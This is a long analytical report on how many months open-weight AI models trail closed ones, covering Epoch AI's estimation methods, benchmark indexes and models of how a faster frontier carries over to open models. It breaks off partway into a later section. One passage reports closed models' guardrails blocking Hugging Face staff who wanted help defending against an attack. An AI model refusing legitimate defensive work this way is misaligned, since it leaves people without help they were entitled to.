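# The Time Lag Between Closed and Open AI Models, and What It Implies When the Frontier Speeds Up

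## Open models, closed models and the lag between them

The lag between closed and open AI models is the number of months between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open model matching it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's products or an API, which lets software send requests to the developer's servers and receive replies. An open-weight model, or open model, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, most recently estimated the average lag since January 2026 at four months for models in general. The lag matters to arguments about how fast the leading companies should move because it affects how soon others can run comparable models on their own machines.

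### What a release of weights hands over

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion of them, with about 104 billion active at a time, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without Moonshot's involvement, or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on data they choose. Amazon (2026), which published the weights of its own model, Ergo, on 1 December, says customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data.

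Open models differ in how freely people may use them. Epoch's list of models has one label for open weights with unrestricted use and another for those with restricted use. Moonshot lets people use, change and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. This is a legal condition that nothing in the model file enforces.

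### Why nobody can take it back

The developer of a closed model decides who can use it and on what terms, and can change those terms later. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A closed model can also be taken offline, as earlier Fable and Mythos models were under government directives (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

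Moonshot has no such control over K3.1 Pro. If it deleted the file from Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, copies that people had already downloaded would still work. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that publishing the weights also leaves the company unable to monitor how people use them or add safeguards later.

Model size limits this somewhat. A model as large as K3.1 Pro needs very powerful hardware, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* points out, so many users will rent access from a hosting company, which can keep logs and turn customers away. But a customer refused by one host can try another, and some hosts promise not to keep logs. Amazon's cloud service stores neither prompts nor outputs when it runs Ergo, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

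An open developer therefore has to take its precautions against misuse before release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the data and exercises it used to train K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. No outsider has confirmed those figures. The licence also allows fine-tuning, so a user with the right data could try to restore the missing skill.

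This lack of control also helps defenders. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology outlet, reports that when Hugging Face came under attack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their built-in guardrails blocked the requests. Its staff then used GLM, an open Chinese model, for the defence.

### Who leads in December 2026

In this report, as is usual in the field, "the frontier" means the best closed model that the public can use on a given date. Companies may have stronger models in-house. On 3 December 2026 the frontier was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks the models on a common scale, with Fable 5.2 at 368, K3.1 Pro at 337 and Ergo, the best American open model, at 323.

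Both places have challengers. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on one test of long professional assignments, Agents' Last Exam. Amazon reports that Ergo beat K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on programming tasks that Amazon keeps out of training, though the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on the same tasks.

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. @IT, summarising a September survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, names only a few exceptions, including Nvidia's Nemotron. Some companies have switched between open and closed releases. Meta went from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, while OpenAI released GPT-2 openly, kept GPT-3 closed and later released the open model gpt-oss. Not all Chinese models are open. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only by API.

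An open model may be available through an API before its weights are published. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so the model was technically closed for twelve days. During that time, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, published a new version of its main index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, K3.1 Pro had 46, and the best models with published weights had 32. The gap between closed and open models was therefore 12 points if K3.1 Pro counts as open and 26 if it doesn't. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take more than 100. Anyone measuring the lag has to choose between the two dates. To measure what people can run beyond a developer's control, the right date is the day the weights come out.

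### Benchmarks and indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks in real software projects. A model's score on each task depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept its change, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero.

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores no longer differ much. It also covers only one kind of work. A combined index therefore draws on many benchmarks to give each model a single number.

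The simplest index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis uses nine benchmarks and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The choice of tests and weights has a large effect on the results. K3.1 Pro leads every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which carries 10% of the index, with 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which carries 15%, it scores 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, in which tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight.

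A weighted average also works poorly for comparing models from different periods, because old models were never run on the new tests and new models get full marks on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this with item response theory, a method examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show how A and B compare, and Epoch can use that comparison to estimate how hard tests 1 and 3 are. It does this across 41 benchmarks at once.

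*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, puts a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty on the same numerical scale. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results, and C, after rescaling, is the ECI. GPT-4 as of March 2023 comes out at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-5.5 at about 158. These are estimates with wide margins. Epoch gives the open model Kimi K2.6 a value of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3.

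Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is also built with item response theory. It is separate from the weighted average, so the same model can score 46 on one and 337 on the other.

### Time lag and score gap

On a graph of the best closed and best open scores over time, both curves rise, with the open curve below and to the right of the closed one. The vertical distance between them on a given day is the score gap, and the horizontal distance at a given score is the time lag.

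Here is an invented case, with the best score on each side at four dates:

| Date | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 90 |
| 1 April | 110 | 90 |
| 1 July | 120 | 90 |
| 1 September | 120 | 110 |

On 1 September the score gap is 10 points, 120 minus 110. The first model in the closed-model column to reach the open model's score of 110 did so on 1 April, so the time lag is five months.

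Points on an index have no natural size, so a 10-point gap may mean a lot at one level and little at another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The time lag avoids this problem. Rescaling the index doesn't change the date on which a closed model first reached the open model's level, as long as better models still score higher. A different set of benchmarks can change the lag, because it may change the order of the models.

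The measured lag can change sharply with a small difference in score, because the best score rises in steps, only when somebody releases a better model. If the open model in the table had scored one point higher, at 111, its lag would have been two months instead of five, because the first closed model to reach 111 was the one that scored 120 on 1 July. A single open release is therefore an unreliable guide to the lag, and an average over many releases is better.

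### Looking back and looking forward

On any given day, the lag can mean how long ago the frontier first reached the level of today's best open model, or how long it will take an open model to match the current frontier.

Only the backward-looking question can be answered when it is asked, because both dates are already known. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. He warns against reading this gap as the distance to the best closed model. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the closed Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

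Even when looking back, the measured lag depends on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level of capability, but by 3 December Raschka's count for the same two models was 93 days. The 64 days are how long open models took to match that level. The 93 days are how long ago a closed model reached the highest level that open models had matched so far, so that count grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

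By 3 December, 24 days after Fable 5.2's score of 368 was first reached, no open model had matched it, so the lag at that level was at least 24 days and otherwise unknown. People preparing for a new capability to spread need to know the full lag, but they have to estimate it from the lags at lower levels that open models have already reached. That estimate is good only if the lag holds steady as the frontier moves.

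The claim examined here assumes that open models always reach a given level of capability a fixed number of months after closed models do. If so, anything that gets the frontier to that level sooner also gets open models there sooner, by the same amount. A company that speeds up its own closed models would then also speed up the models that anyone can download and nobody can withdraw.

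## How a fixed lag carries a frontier speed-up to open models

The assumption that the lag is fixed fits in one line. Write F(t) for the score of the best closed model in month t, O(t) for the score of the best open model, and L for the lag in months. Then

O(t) = F(t − L)

Under the fixed-lag rule, open capability today equals frontier capability L months ago. If the lag L is four months, the best open model in December matches the August score of the best closed model. On a graph, the open curve is the closed curve moved four months to the right. The formulas and worked figures below are this report's own calculations unless they have a citation.

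### What follows from the rule

If open models lag closed models by a fixed L months, and closed models first reach a score in month T, open models reach it in month T + L. If closed models reach the score six months earlier, open models do too, however long the lag is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, compared with four months for models in general. If that longer lag held, a frontier speed-up would still bring open cyber capability forward by the same amount.

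The rule also determines how fast open models improve. Taking the rate of change of both sides gives

O′(t) = F′(t − L)

where the dash means points gained per month. Open models improve at the speed the frontier had L months earlier. If the frontier doubles its speed in January, open models double theirs in May. Until May nothing changes for them, because they are still reaching scores that closed models reached before January.

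The score gap is F(t) − F(t − L), which is whatever the frontier has gained in the past L months. At a steady speed this becomes

score gap = rate × L

If closed models gain 15 index points a year and open models lag by four months, the gap is 5 points. If the frontier speeds up to 30 points a year, the gap grows to 10 points over the next four months and stays there, although open models are still four months behind. A widening score gap therefore doesn't mean that open models are taking longer to catch up. Likewise, a shrinking gap doesn't mean that the lag is getting shorter. On a test where closed models already score 97%, they have little left to gain, so the gap closes even if the lag stays the same.

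Fifteen points a year is a realistic rate of progress on the ECI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculates 14.3 points a year for OpenAI's models and 18.1 for Anthropic's, excluding Claude Mythos Preview.

At that speed, though, the averages that Epoch AI reports for early 2026 don't quite fit the formula. Epoch reports a lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points, but a four-month lag accounts for only 5 points. Much of the difference probably arises because Epoch counts an open model as matching a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. When it requires the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag is six months, which accounts for 7.5 points.

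### Earlier versions of the idea

Several writers have described the pattern less formally. The blogger solresol writes that capabilities appear first in specialist systems, then in frontier general models, then in open-weight models and eventually on ordinary office computers, so anyone can forecast what everyone else will get by watching the specialist systems. The investor Tunguz describes a cycle in which closed developers move ahead, open ones close the gap and the whole market speeds up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the gap between open models and the frontier a "constant-ish lag". None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much sooner open models would arrive if the frontier sped up.

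scaling01 tested whether one group's curve is a delayed copy of the other's, comparing Chinese with American companies rather than open with closed models. (Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the comparison is a fair stand-in.) If Chinese companies were following the same path some months late, their fastest progress would be no faster than the Americans' fastest. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was. Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, had higher top speeds than the American companies, and adjusting for the index's ceiling of 100 didn't change that. scaling01 offers several possible reasons, including that following is easier than leading, that developers can train for these particular tests, and that Moonshot and Z.ai are simply the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

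### Two rival rules

Open models could also stay a fixed number of points behind the frontier, whatever its speed. This is the fixed-gap rule:

O(t) = F(t) − G

where G is the score gap. A faster frontier covers those G points in less time, so the lag in months shrinks.

A theoretical case for something like this comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5, because chips had become cheaper and algorithms more economical. They write this as

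p = f(i)

where i is the money a developer spends on computing, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f is a function that rises over time as chips and algorithms improve. Rising efficiency has an access effect, which is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, which is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. An improvement that lets a small developer match last year's best model also lets the biggest spenders build a better one. Older capabilities spread while the biggest spenders keep their lead.

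The gap is fixed if we also assume that each doubling of effective computing power (money multiplied by efficiency) adds the same number of index points. A developer that always spends ten times as much as a rival then stays 3.3 doublings ahead, and so a constant number of points ahead. Faster gains in efficiency raise both developers' scores equally and shorten the time lag between them. Pilz and colleagues don't make this assumption, and they describe their curves as purely conceptual. They expect the gap to widen in practice, because the biggest spenders have raised their budgets faster than others and increasingly keep their new algorithms to themselves.

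The fixed-gap rule becomes less reliable when the frontier moves very fast. Epoch points out that even a developer who immediately knew how to copy a new closed model would still have to train its own, which might take three months. Training would not take half as long just because the frontier was moving twice as fast.

The other rival is the independent-progress rule:

O(t) = O(0) + s × t

where s is the open developers' own speed. Closed companies can speed up as much as they like and open models will arrive no sooner.

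Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, comes closest to this view in his newsletter, Interconnects. He expects open developers to eventually stop trying to match Claude and GPT and instead build cheap models for narrower business tasks, either because they can't afford ever more research or because their customers want low prices. This is a forecast about business strategy, and he thinks both open and closed models will keep improving quickly.

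scaling01 makes a similar assumption when forecasting the date at which Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview. Looking back, Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model of July 2026, was four to five months behind the American frontier on the ECI. Under a fixed lag the wait for the next level would be about the same. But scaling01 extends the Chinese companies' own, slower trend, and on that trend they don't reach the estimated score of Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its release. The forecast is uncertain, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend gives an earlier central date, 23 December 2026, but that is still more than eight months after the release.

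Open models' progress is unlikely to be completely independent of the frontier while their developers learn so much from closed models. Anthropic argues that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. It says the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers on a large scale when a new Claude model came out, and switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is Anthropic's account of a competitor, but it suggests that a follower can start learning from a new frontier model almost as soon as it is released.

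Open models might also speed up by less than the frontier does. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes an earlier forecast of "far more divergence" between the two because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. The article argues that this forecast was already doing badly, since the gap seemed to be closing and Epoch estimated it at about a year at the time.

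As long as the frontier moves at a steady speed and open models match that speed, all three rules give the same results. The lag and the score gap both stay constant, so nobody can tell whether open developers are following the frontier or just happen to be moving equally fast. Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points from 2023 to October 2025, and a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points in early 2026. Neither figure changed much, so these averages alone can't show whether the lag or the gap is fixed, which would require data from a period in which the frontier changed speed.

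### One speed-up, three outcomes

The frontier gains 15 index points a year, or 1.25 a month, so closed models will reach a level 30 points above today's best closed model in month 24. Open models are four months behind, which is 5 points at this speed, so they have 35 points to gain and will reach the same level in month 28.

If closed companies double their speed from today, to 2.5 points a month, they cover the 30 points in 12 months and arrive a year early. The date open models arrive depends on the rule.

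Under the fixed-lag rule, open models reach the level in month 16, four months after closed models. They gain 5 points at the old speed in the first four months, which brings them to today's frontier, and 30 points at the new speed in the next 12. Under the fixed-gap rule, they reach the level in month 14, when closed models have gained 35 points and are 5 points past it. Under the independent-progress rule, they still have to gain 35 points at 1.25 a month, so they arrive in month 28, as before.

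Pass-through is how many months sooner open models reach a given level for each month sooner the frontier reaches it. Economists use the term for the share of a cost change that shows up in prices. Here the frontier reaches the level 12 months sooner, so pass-through is the number of months sooner that open models reach it, divided by 12.

| Rule | Closed models arrive | Open models arrive | Months between them | Months open models save | Pass-through |
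|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, no speed-up | month 24 | month 28 | 4 | – | – |
| Fixed lag | month 12 | month 16 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Fixed gap | month 12 | month 14 | 2 | 14 | about 1.17 |
| Independent progress | month 12 | month 28 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Under a fixed gap, pass-through is above 1 because open models save time on the last 5 points as well as on the first 30. In general, it is 1 + G/D, where G is the gap in points and D is the number of points between today's frontier and the level in question. With a 5-point gap, pass-through would be 2 for a level 5 points ahead. For very distant levels it is close to 1, so the fixed-lag and fixed-gap rules give almost the same saving.

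A fixed lag and a fixed gap still differ in how long open models take to follow closed ones. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period", because that is when governments and companies can prepare defences. This period starts a year earlier in both cases, but it stays the same length under a fixed lag and halves under a fixed gap.

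Pass-through could plausibly fall between 0 and 1. Epoch notes that frontier companies can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if nothing else changed. Suppose open developers pick up only half of the extra speed. They then gain 1.875 points a month and cover 35 points in just under 19 months. This saves them just over nine months, compared with 12 for the frontier, a pass-through of about 0.78. With all of the extra speed from the start, they would save 14 months, so losing half of it reduces the saving by only a third. The reduction is less than half because the first increase in speed saves more time than the next one.

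### A single jump

The frontier can also move ahead in one large step. Suppose a closed company releases a model 10 points above the trend, and progress then continues at 15 points a year. The extra 10 points equal eight months of progress at that rate, so closed models reach 30 points above the pre-release frontier in month 16 instead of month 24. Under the fixed-lag rule, open models make the same jump four months later and reach that level in month 20 instead of month 28. The score gap grows from 5 points to 15 on the day of the release and returns to 5 when open models make their jump.

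Under the fixed-gap rule, open models also arrive in month 20, but they would have to jump 10 points on the day the closed model came out, before anyone outside the company had studied it.

Past jumps have reached open models after a delay. The open Mixtral 8x7B moved towards the level of GPT-4 in late 2023, but OpenAI's GPT-4o then went further ahead. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o first came out. It scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on an average of four tests compiled by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Epoch says several companies also followed OpenAI's o1 within months. o1 was the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering.

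### A pause

Suppose that closed companies release nothing better for a year, while open developers are free to continue. Under the fixed-lag rule, open models keep improving for four months, until they match the best closed models. They then make no progress until month 16, four months after closed companies start releasing better models again.

That is implausible. Open developers would still have their staff, chips and data. Losing the stronger models they had been learning from might well slow them down, but it would not make them stop. The fixed-gap rule's prediction is even less plausible here, because open models would stop on the first day, 5 points short of the frontier. Under the independent-progress rule, they would pass the closed models in month 4 and be 10 points ahead by the end of the year. The most likely outcome is somewhere between the two, with open models overtaking closed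 ones more slowly than the independent-progress rule predicts.

The fixed-lag rule therefore only describes what happens while closed companies keep advancing and open developers keep chasing them. Even strong evidence that open models speed up one for one with the frontier, a pass-through of 1, wouldn't show that they would also slow down one for one. If the frontier advanced more slowly than open developers could by themselves, open developers would close the lag and might overtake the closed companies.

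Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a pause by the leading developers by considering only costs. A pause works best while few developers can build the models in question. During a long pause, falling training costs gradually let other developers build them, and stopping those developers might take global coordination and strict oversight of computing resources.

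## How Epoch AI calculates the lag

The four-month lag in the examples above is the third general estimate that Epoch AI has published. The first, from 2024, was about a year, and the second, from October 2025, was three and a half months. Open models got closer to the frontier in that time, but much of the drop comes from a change in how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up.

| Published | Models or dates covered | Average lag | Average score gap |
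|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | notable models since 2018 | about a year (5 to 22 months, depending on the test) | – |
| 30 October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 ECI points (0 to 14) |
| 29 May 2026 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 ECI points (7 to 11) |

The ranges in the last two rows are 90% confidence intervals. Epoch gave no interval for the four-month figure. Epoch rounded the 3.5 months down to three in its headline, so people often quote the October estimate as three months.

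### Test by test in 2024

According to TIME, Ben Cottier and his colleagues at Epoch studied hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the top models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used to train each model, which has historically been a good guide to capability. Cottier said the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that version came out.

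The lag varied widely between tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models, gives the range in Epoch's report as 5 to 22 months.

The choice of test can matter a lot. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%, according to results Epoch AI published later. That was about level with GPT-4o, a closed model released two months earlier, which scored 49%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%.

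Cottier's team expected the gap to close quickly, and TIME suggested that Meta's next model, Llama 4, might shrink it. Llama 4 disappointed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap instead, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

In February 2025 Epoch updated a comparison on two tests, this time reporting score differences instead of a time lag. OpenAI's o1 beat the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Converting those differences into months requires the date when a closed model first reached Phi-4's scores.

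### One index in October 2025

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI replaced the separate tests with its combined index, the ECI. It plotted the best closed-model score and the best open-model score over time, measured the time between the two lines at each score both had reached, and averaged those gaps.

Because the scores are estimates, Epoch counted an open model as caught up if the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch counted it as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months.

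The gap has varied a lot around its average, and Epoch notes that it sometimes closed completely. For example, Llama 3.1 405B rated on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

This way of averaging leaves out any level that open models haven't reached yet, no matter how long the wait has been. In October 2025, the highest-scoring open model was DeepSeek R1's May version, at 139.6. OpenAI's o3 had scored 144 in April, and GPT-5 had scored 150 in August. Open models had gone six months without matching o3, but the average excluded that wait, which made the lag look shorter.

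Epoch said the latest gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer open models such as gpt-oss-120b hadn't taken enough tests to get a score. It expected them to beat DeepSeek R1. In the scores Epoch published in 2026, gpt-oss-120b scores slightly below R1, at 140.8 to R1's 142.2. But the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which also had no score in October, is well above both at 145.8.

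### Why a year became three and a half months

The two estimates cover some of the same period, and in both, the longest lag in that period was in matching the first GPT-4. Open models took 16 months to do so in the 2024 study and 14 months in the 2025 one. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses WeirdML, a separate test of unusual machine-learning tasks, also finds that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4's capability.

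The disagreement is mostly about the period after GPT-4. On the ECI, closed models barely improved for a year after GPT-4's release. Claude 3 Opus, released at the end of February 2024, scored 126.8 against GPT-4's 126. An open model that slightly surpassed GPT-4 therefore also surpassed nearly everything released in the following year. Llama 3.1 405B did so in July 2024 with a score of 128, just behind the two-month-old GPT-4o and within the margin of error of the one-month-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.

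The same Llama release therefore reached GPT-4's level with a 16-month lag and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's with a one-month lag. Cottier used the 16-month lag as an example. The 2025 average includes both long and short lags, along with those of the 2025 DeepSeek models, which also followed the frontier fairly closely.

Counting ties as catching up shortens the average further, but it accounts for only two of the 16 months in GPT-4's case. The rest of the difference comes from using a single index and from starting the count in 2023, whereas the 2024 study went back to 2018.

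### The 2026 procedure

For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch kept the index and the allowance for ties but changed the way it averaged. Instead of going up the index level by level, Epoch AI went through the calendar from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which is 148 days. For each day it did the following:

1. It found the open model with the highest ECI score released by that day.
2. It compared that model with each model that had held the overall record in the past.
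3. It looked for the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open model.
4. It counted the days since then. That number is the lag for the day.

The average of the daily lags is four months.

The result depends on what "significantly better" means in the third step. Epoch tests for this with a bootstrap, a standard way of measuring how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. The ECI is calculated from a large collection of benchmark scores. Epoch draws scores at random from that collection, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as it started with. Some scores therefore appear more than once and others not at all. Epoch then recalculates every model's ECI from this new sample, and repeats the process many times.

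In each sample, Epoch checks whether the open model or the old record holder came out ahead. Epoch treats the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the samples, so with 1,000 samples it could lose 950 times and still pass.

The comparison is paired, meaning that Epoch compares the two models' scores from the same sample. This matters because a sample can raise or lower many models' scores together. If the samples that give Kimi K2.6 a high score also give GPT-5.5 a high score, GPT-5.5 may score higher in nearly every sample even though their ranges overlap (148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5).

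The 5% rule favours open models. It also makes it easier for a model that has taken few tests to tie, because its bootstrap scores vary widely and it needs to win only one sample in 20. More testing could therefore lengthen the measured lag without any change in the models.

Epoch's stricter rule, under which the open model's own score must be higher, gives six months instead of four.

### Kimi K2.6, worked through

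Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That is above GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. Under the stricter rule, the lag runs from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, so it was 153 days, or about five months, on the day K2.6 came out.

Under the 5% rule the lag is probably shorter. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 153.7, only two points above K2.6. The first closed models above 155 were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February 2026. If K2.6 beats the December models in at least 5% of the samples but beats the February ones less often than that, its lag on release day would be about two and a half months. We can't tell from the published scores alone whether it does, but if so, two reasonable rules could give the same model lags of five months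 and two and a half months.

The table covers the whole period using the same calculation. For each date, it lists the best open model, a closed model that had already scored higher, and the lag under the stricter rule, calculated from Epoch's published scores and release dates.

| Best open model | Score | Dates in 2026 | Closed model ahead of it | Lag over those dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 1–26 January | o3 (16 April 2025) | 8.5 to 9.4 months |
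| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 27 January–6 April | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 5.7 to 8.0 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 7–19 April | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 8.0 to 8.4 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 20 April–28 May | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.0 to 6.3 months |

These lags average about seven months over the 148 days, somewhat more than the six months Epoch reports for its stricter rule. Near-ties could explain part of the difference. The average daily score gap calculated from the same models is 8 points, the same as Epoch's.

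Epoch allows for ties because models can't be measured precisely enough to separate very close scores. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 149.94, and GPT-5 scored 150.00. Without this allowance, another tenth of a point for GLM-5.1 would have changed the lag on its release day from 8 months to 4.6.

Over many models, though, the stricter rule's errors should roughly cancel out, because a noisy score is about as likely to be too high as too low. The 5% rule is biased because it counts nearly every doubtful case in the open model's favour. Six months is therefore the better estimate of the typical lag, and four months is closer to the shortest lag the data allow. The six-month estimate gives someone preparing for a capability to reach open models 50% more time.

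### Eight points and four months

The 8-point score gap also fits the six-month figure better. At 15 points a year, it equals about 6.4 months of progress, and even 7 points, the bottom of Epoch's range, equals 5.6 months.

Epoch describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The frontier was moving more slowly than 15 points a year during that time, so 8 points took longer to gain than they would have at that rate.

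The October 2025 figures are also inconsistent. At 15 points a year, a seven-point gap equals 5.6 months, but the reported lag is 3.5 months. In both estimates, Epoch allows for ties when it measures the lag but not when it calculates the score gap.

### Has the gap widened since October?

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as "widening slightly" since October 2025, but the evidence for that is thin. The estimate rose from 3.5 months to 4, which is still well inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch also changed its method, averaging over index levels the first time and over days the second.

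The two score gaps aren't quite comparable either, because Epoch's scores change as it adds results and recalculates the index. GPT-5 has 150 in both editions, but o3 went from 144 in October to 147 in the later one. Epoch described the October gap of 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the later edition.

### What the estimates leave out

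Epoch gives two reasons why its 2026 estimate may be too short. The first is that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

The second reason is that a model needs enough public test results to get an ECI score, and leading companies don't always release their best models. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Leaving out such models doesn't affect the lag behind the public frontier. But companies have some capabilities before the count starts, so the time from a company first having a capability to an open model matching it is longer than the published lag.

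Unscored open models have the opposite effect. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, four days after Kimi K2.6, and Epoch's table has no ECI score for it. If V4-Pro is better than K2.6, the true lag was shorter than Epoch's figure for the last five weeks of the period.

The estimates also leave out the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares models by accuracy and cost on GPQA Diamond. Open models dominate the cheap and middle parts of that comparison, while most of the models at the most accurate end are closed. An open model whose top score is months behind can therefore already be the better buy for someone who doesn't need the highest accuracy.

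In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This is the relevant lag for capability that people can run at home, rather than the lag for the best open model, which may need a data centre.

Epoch's list of its work on open models, with entries up to 29 October 2026, has no general estimate of the lag later than May. Its newer estimates cover particular skills, and include the cyber estimate and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The four-month average therefore predates both Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

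## Other measurements, and why public and held-out tests disagree

Epoch AI's four-month average comes from a single index. Estimates by others, using different methods, range from about two to ten months for 2026. The longest lags come from held-out (or private) tests, whose questions or answers are kept secret so that developers can't train models on them. Open models usually trail further on these than on public tests, and there is more than one possible reason.

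### A clock for every score

Håvard Ihle (2026), who also runs WeirdML, did the analysis of 17 benchmarks that put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Ihle sets a series of target scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, rather than combining the benchmarks into an index. The lag for each target is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached new targets on several benchmarks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same targets on 20 January 2025, so each of those lags is about 4.3 months.

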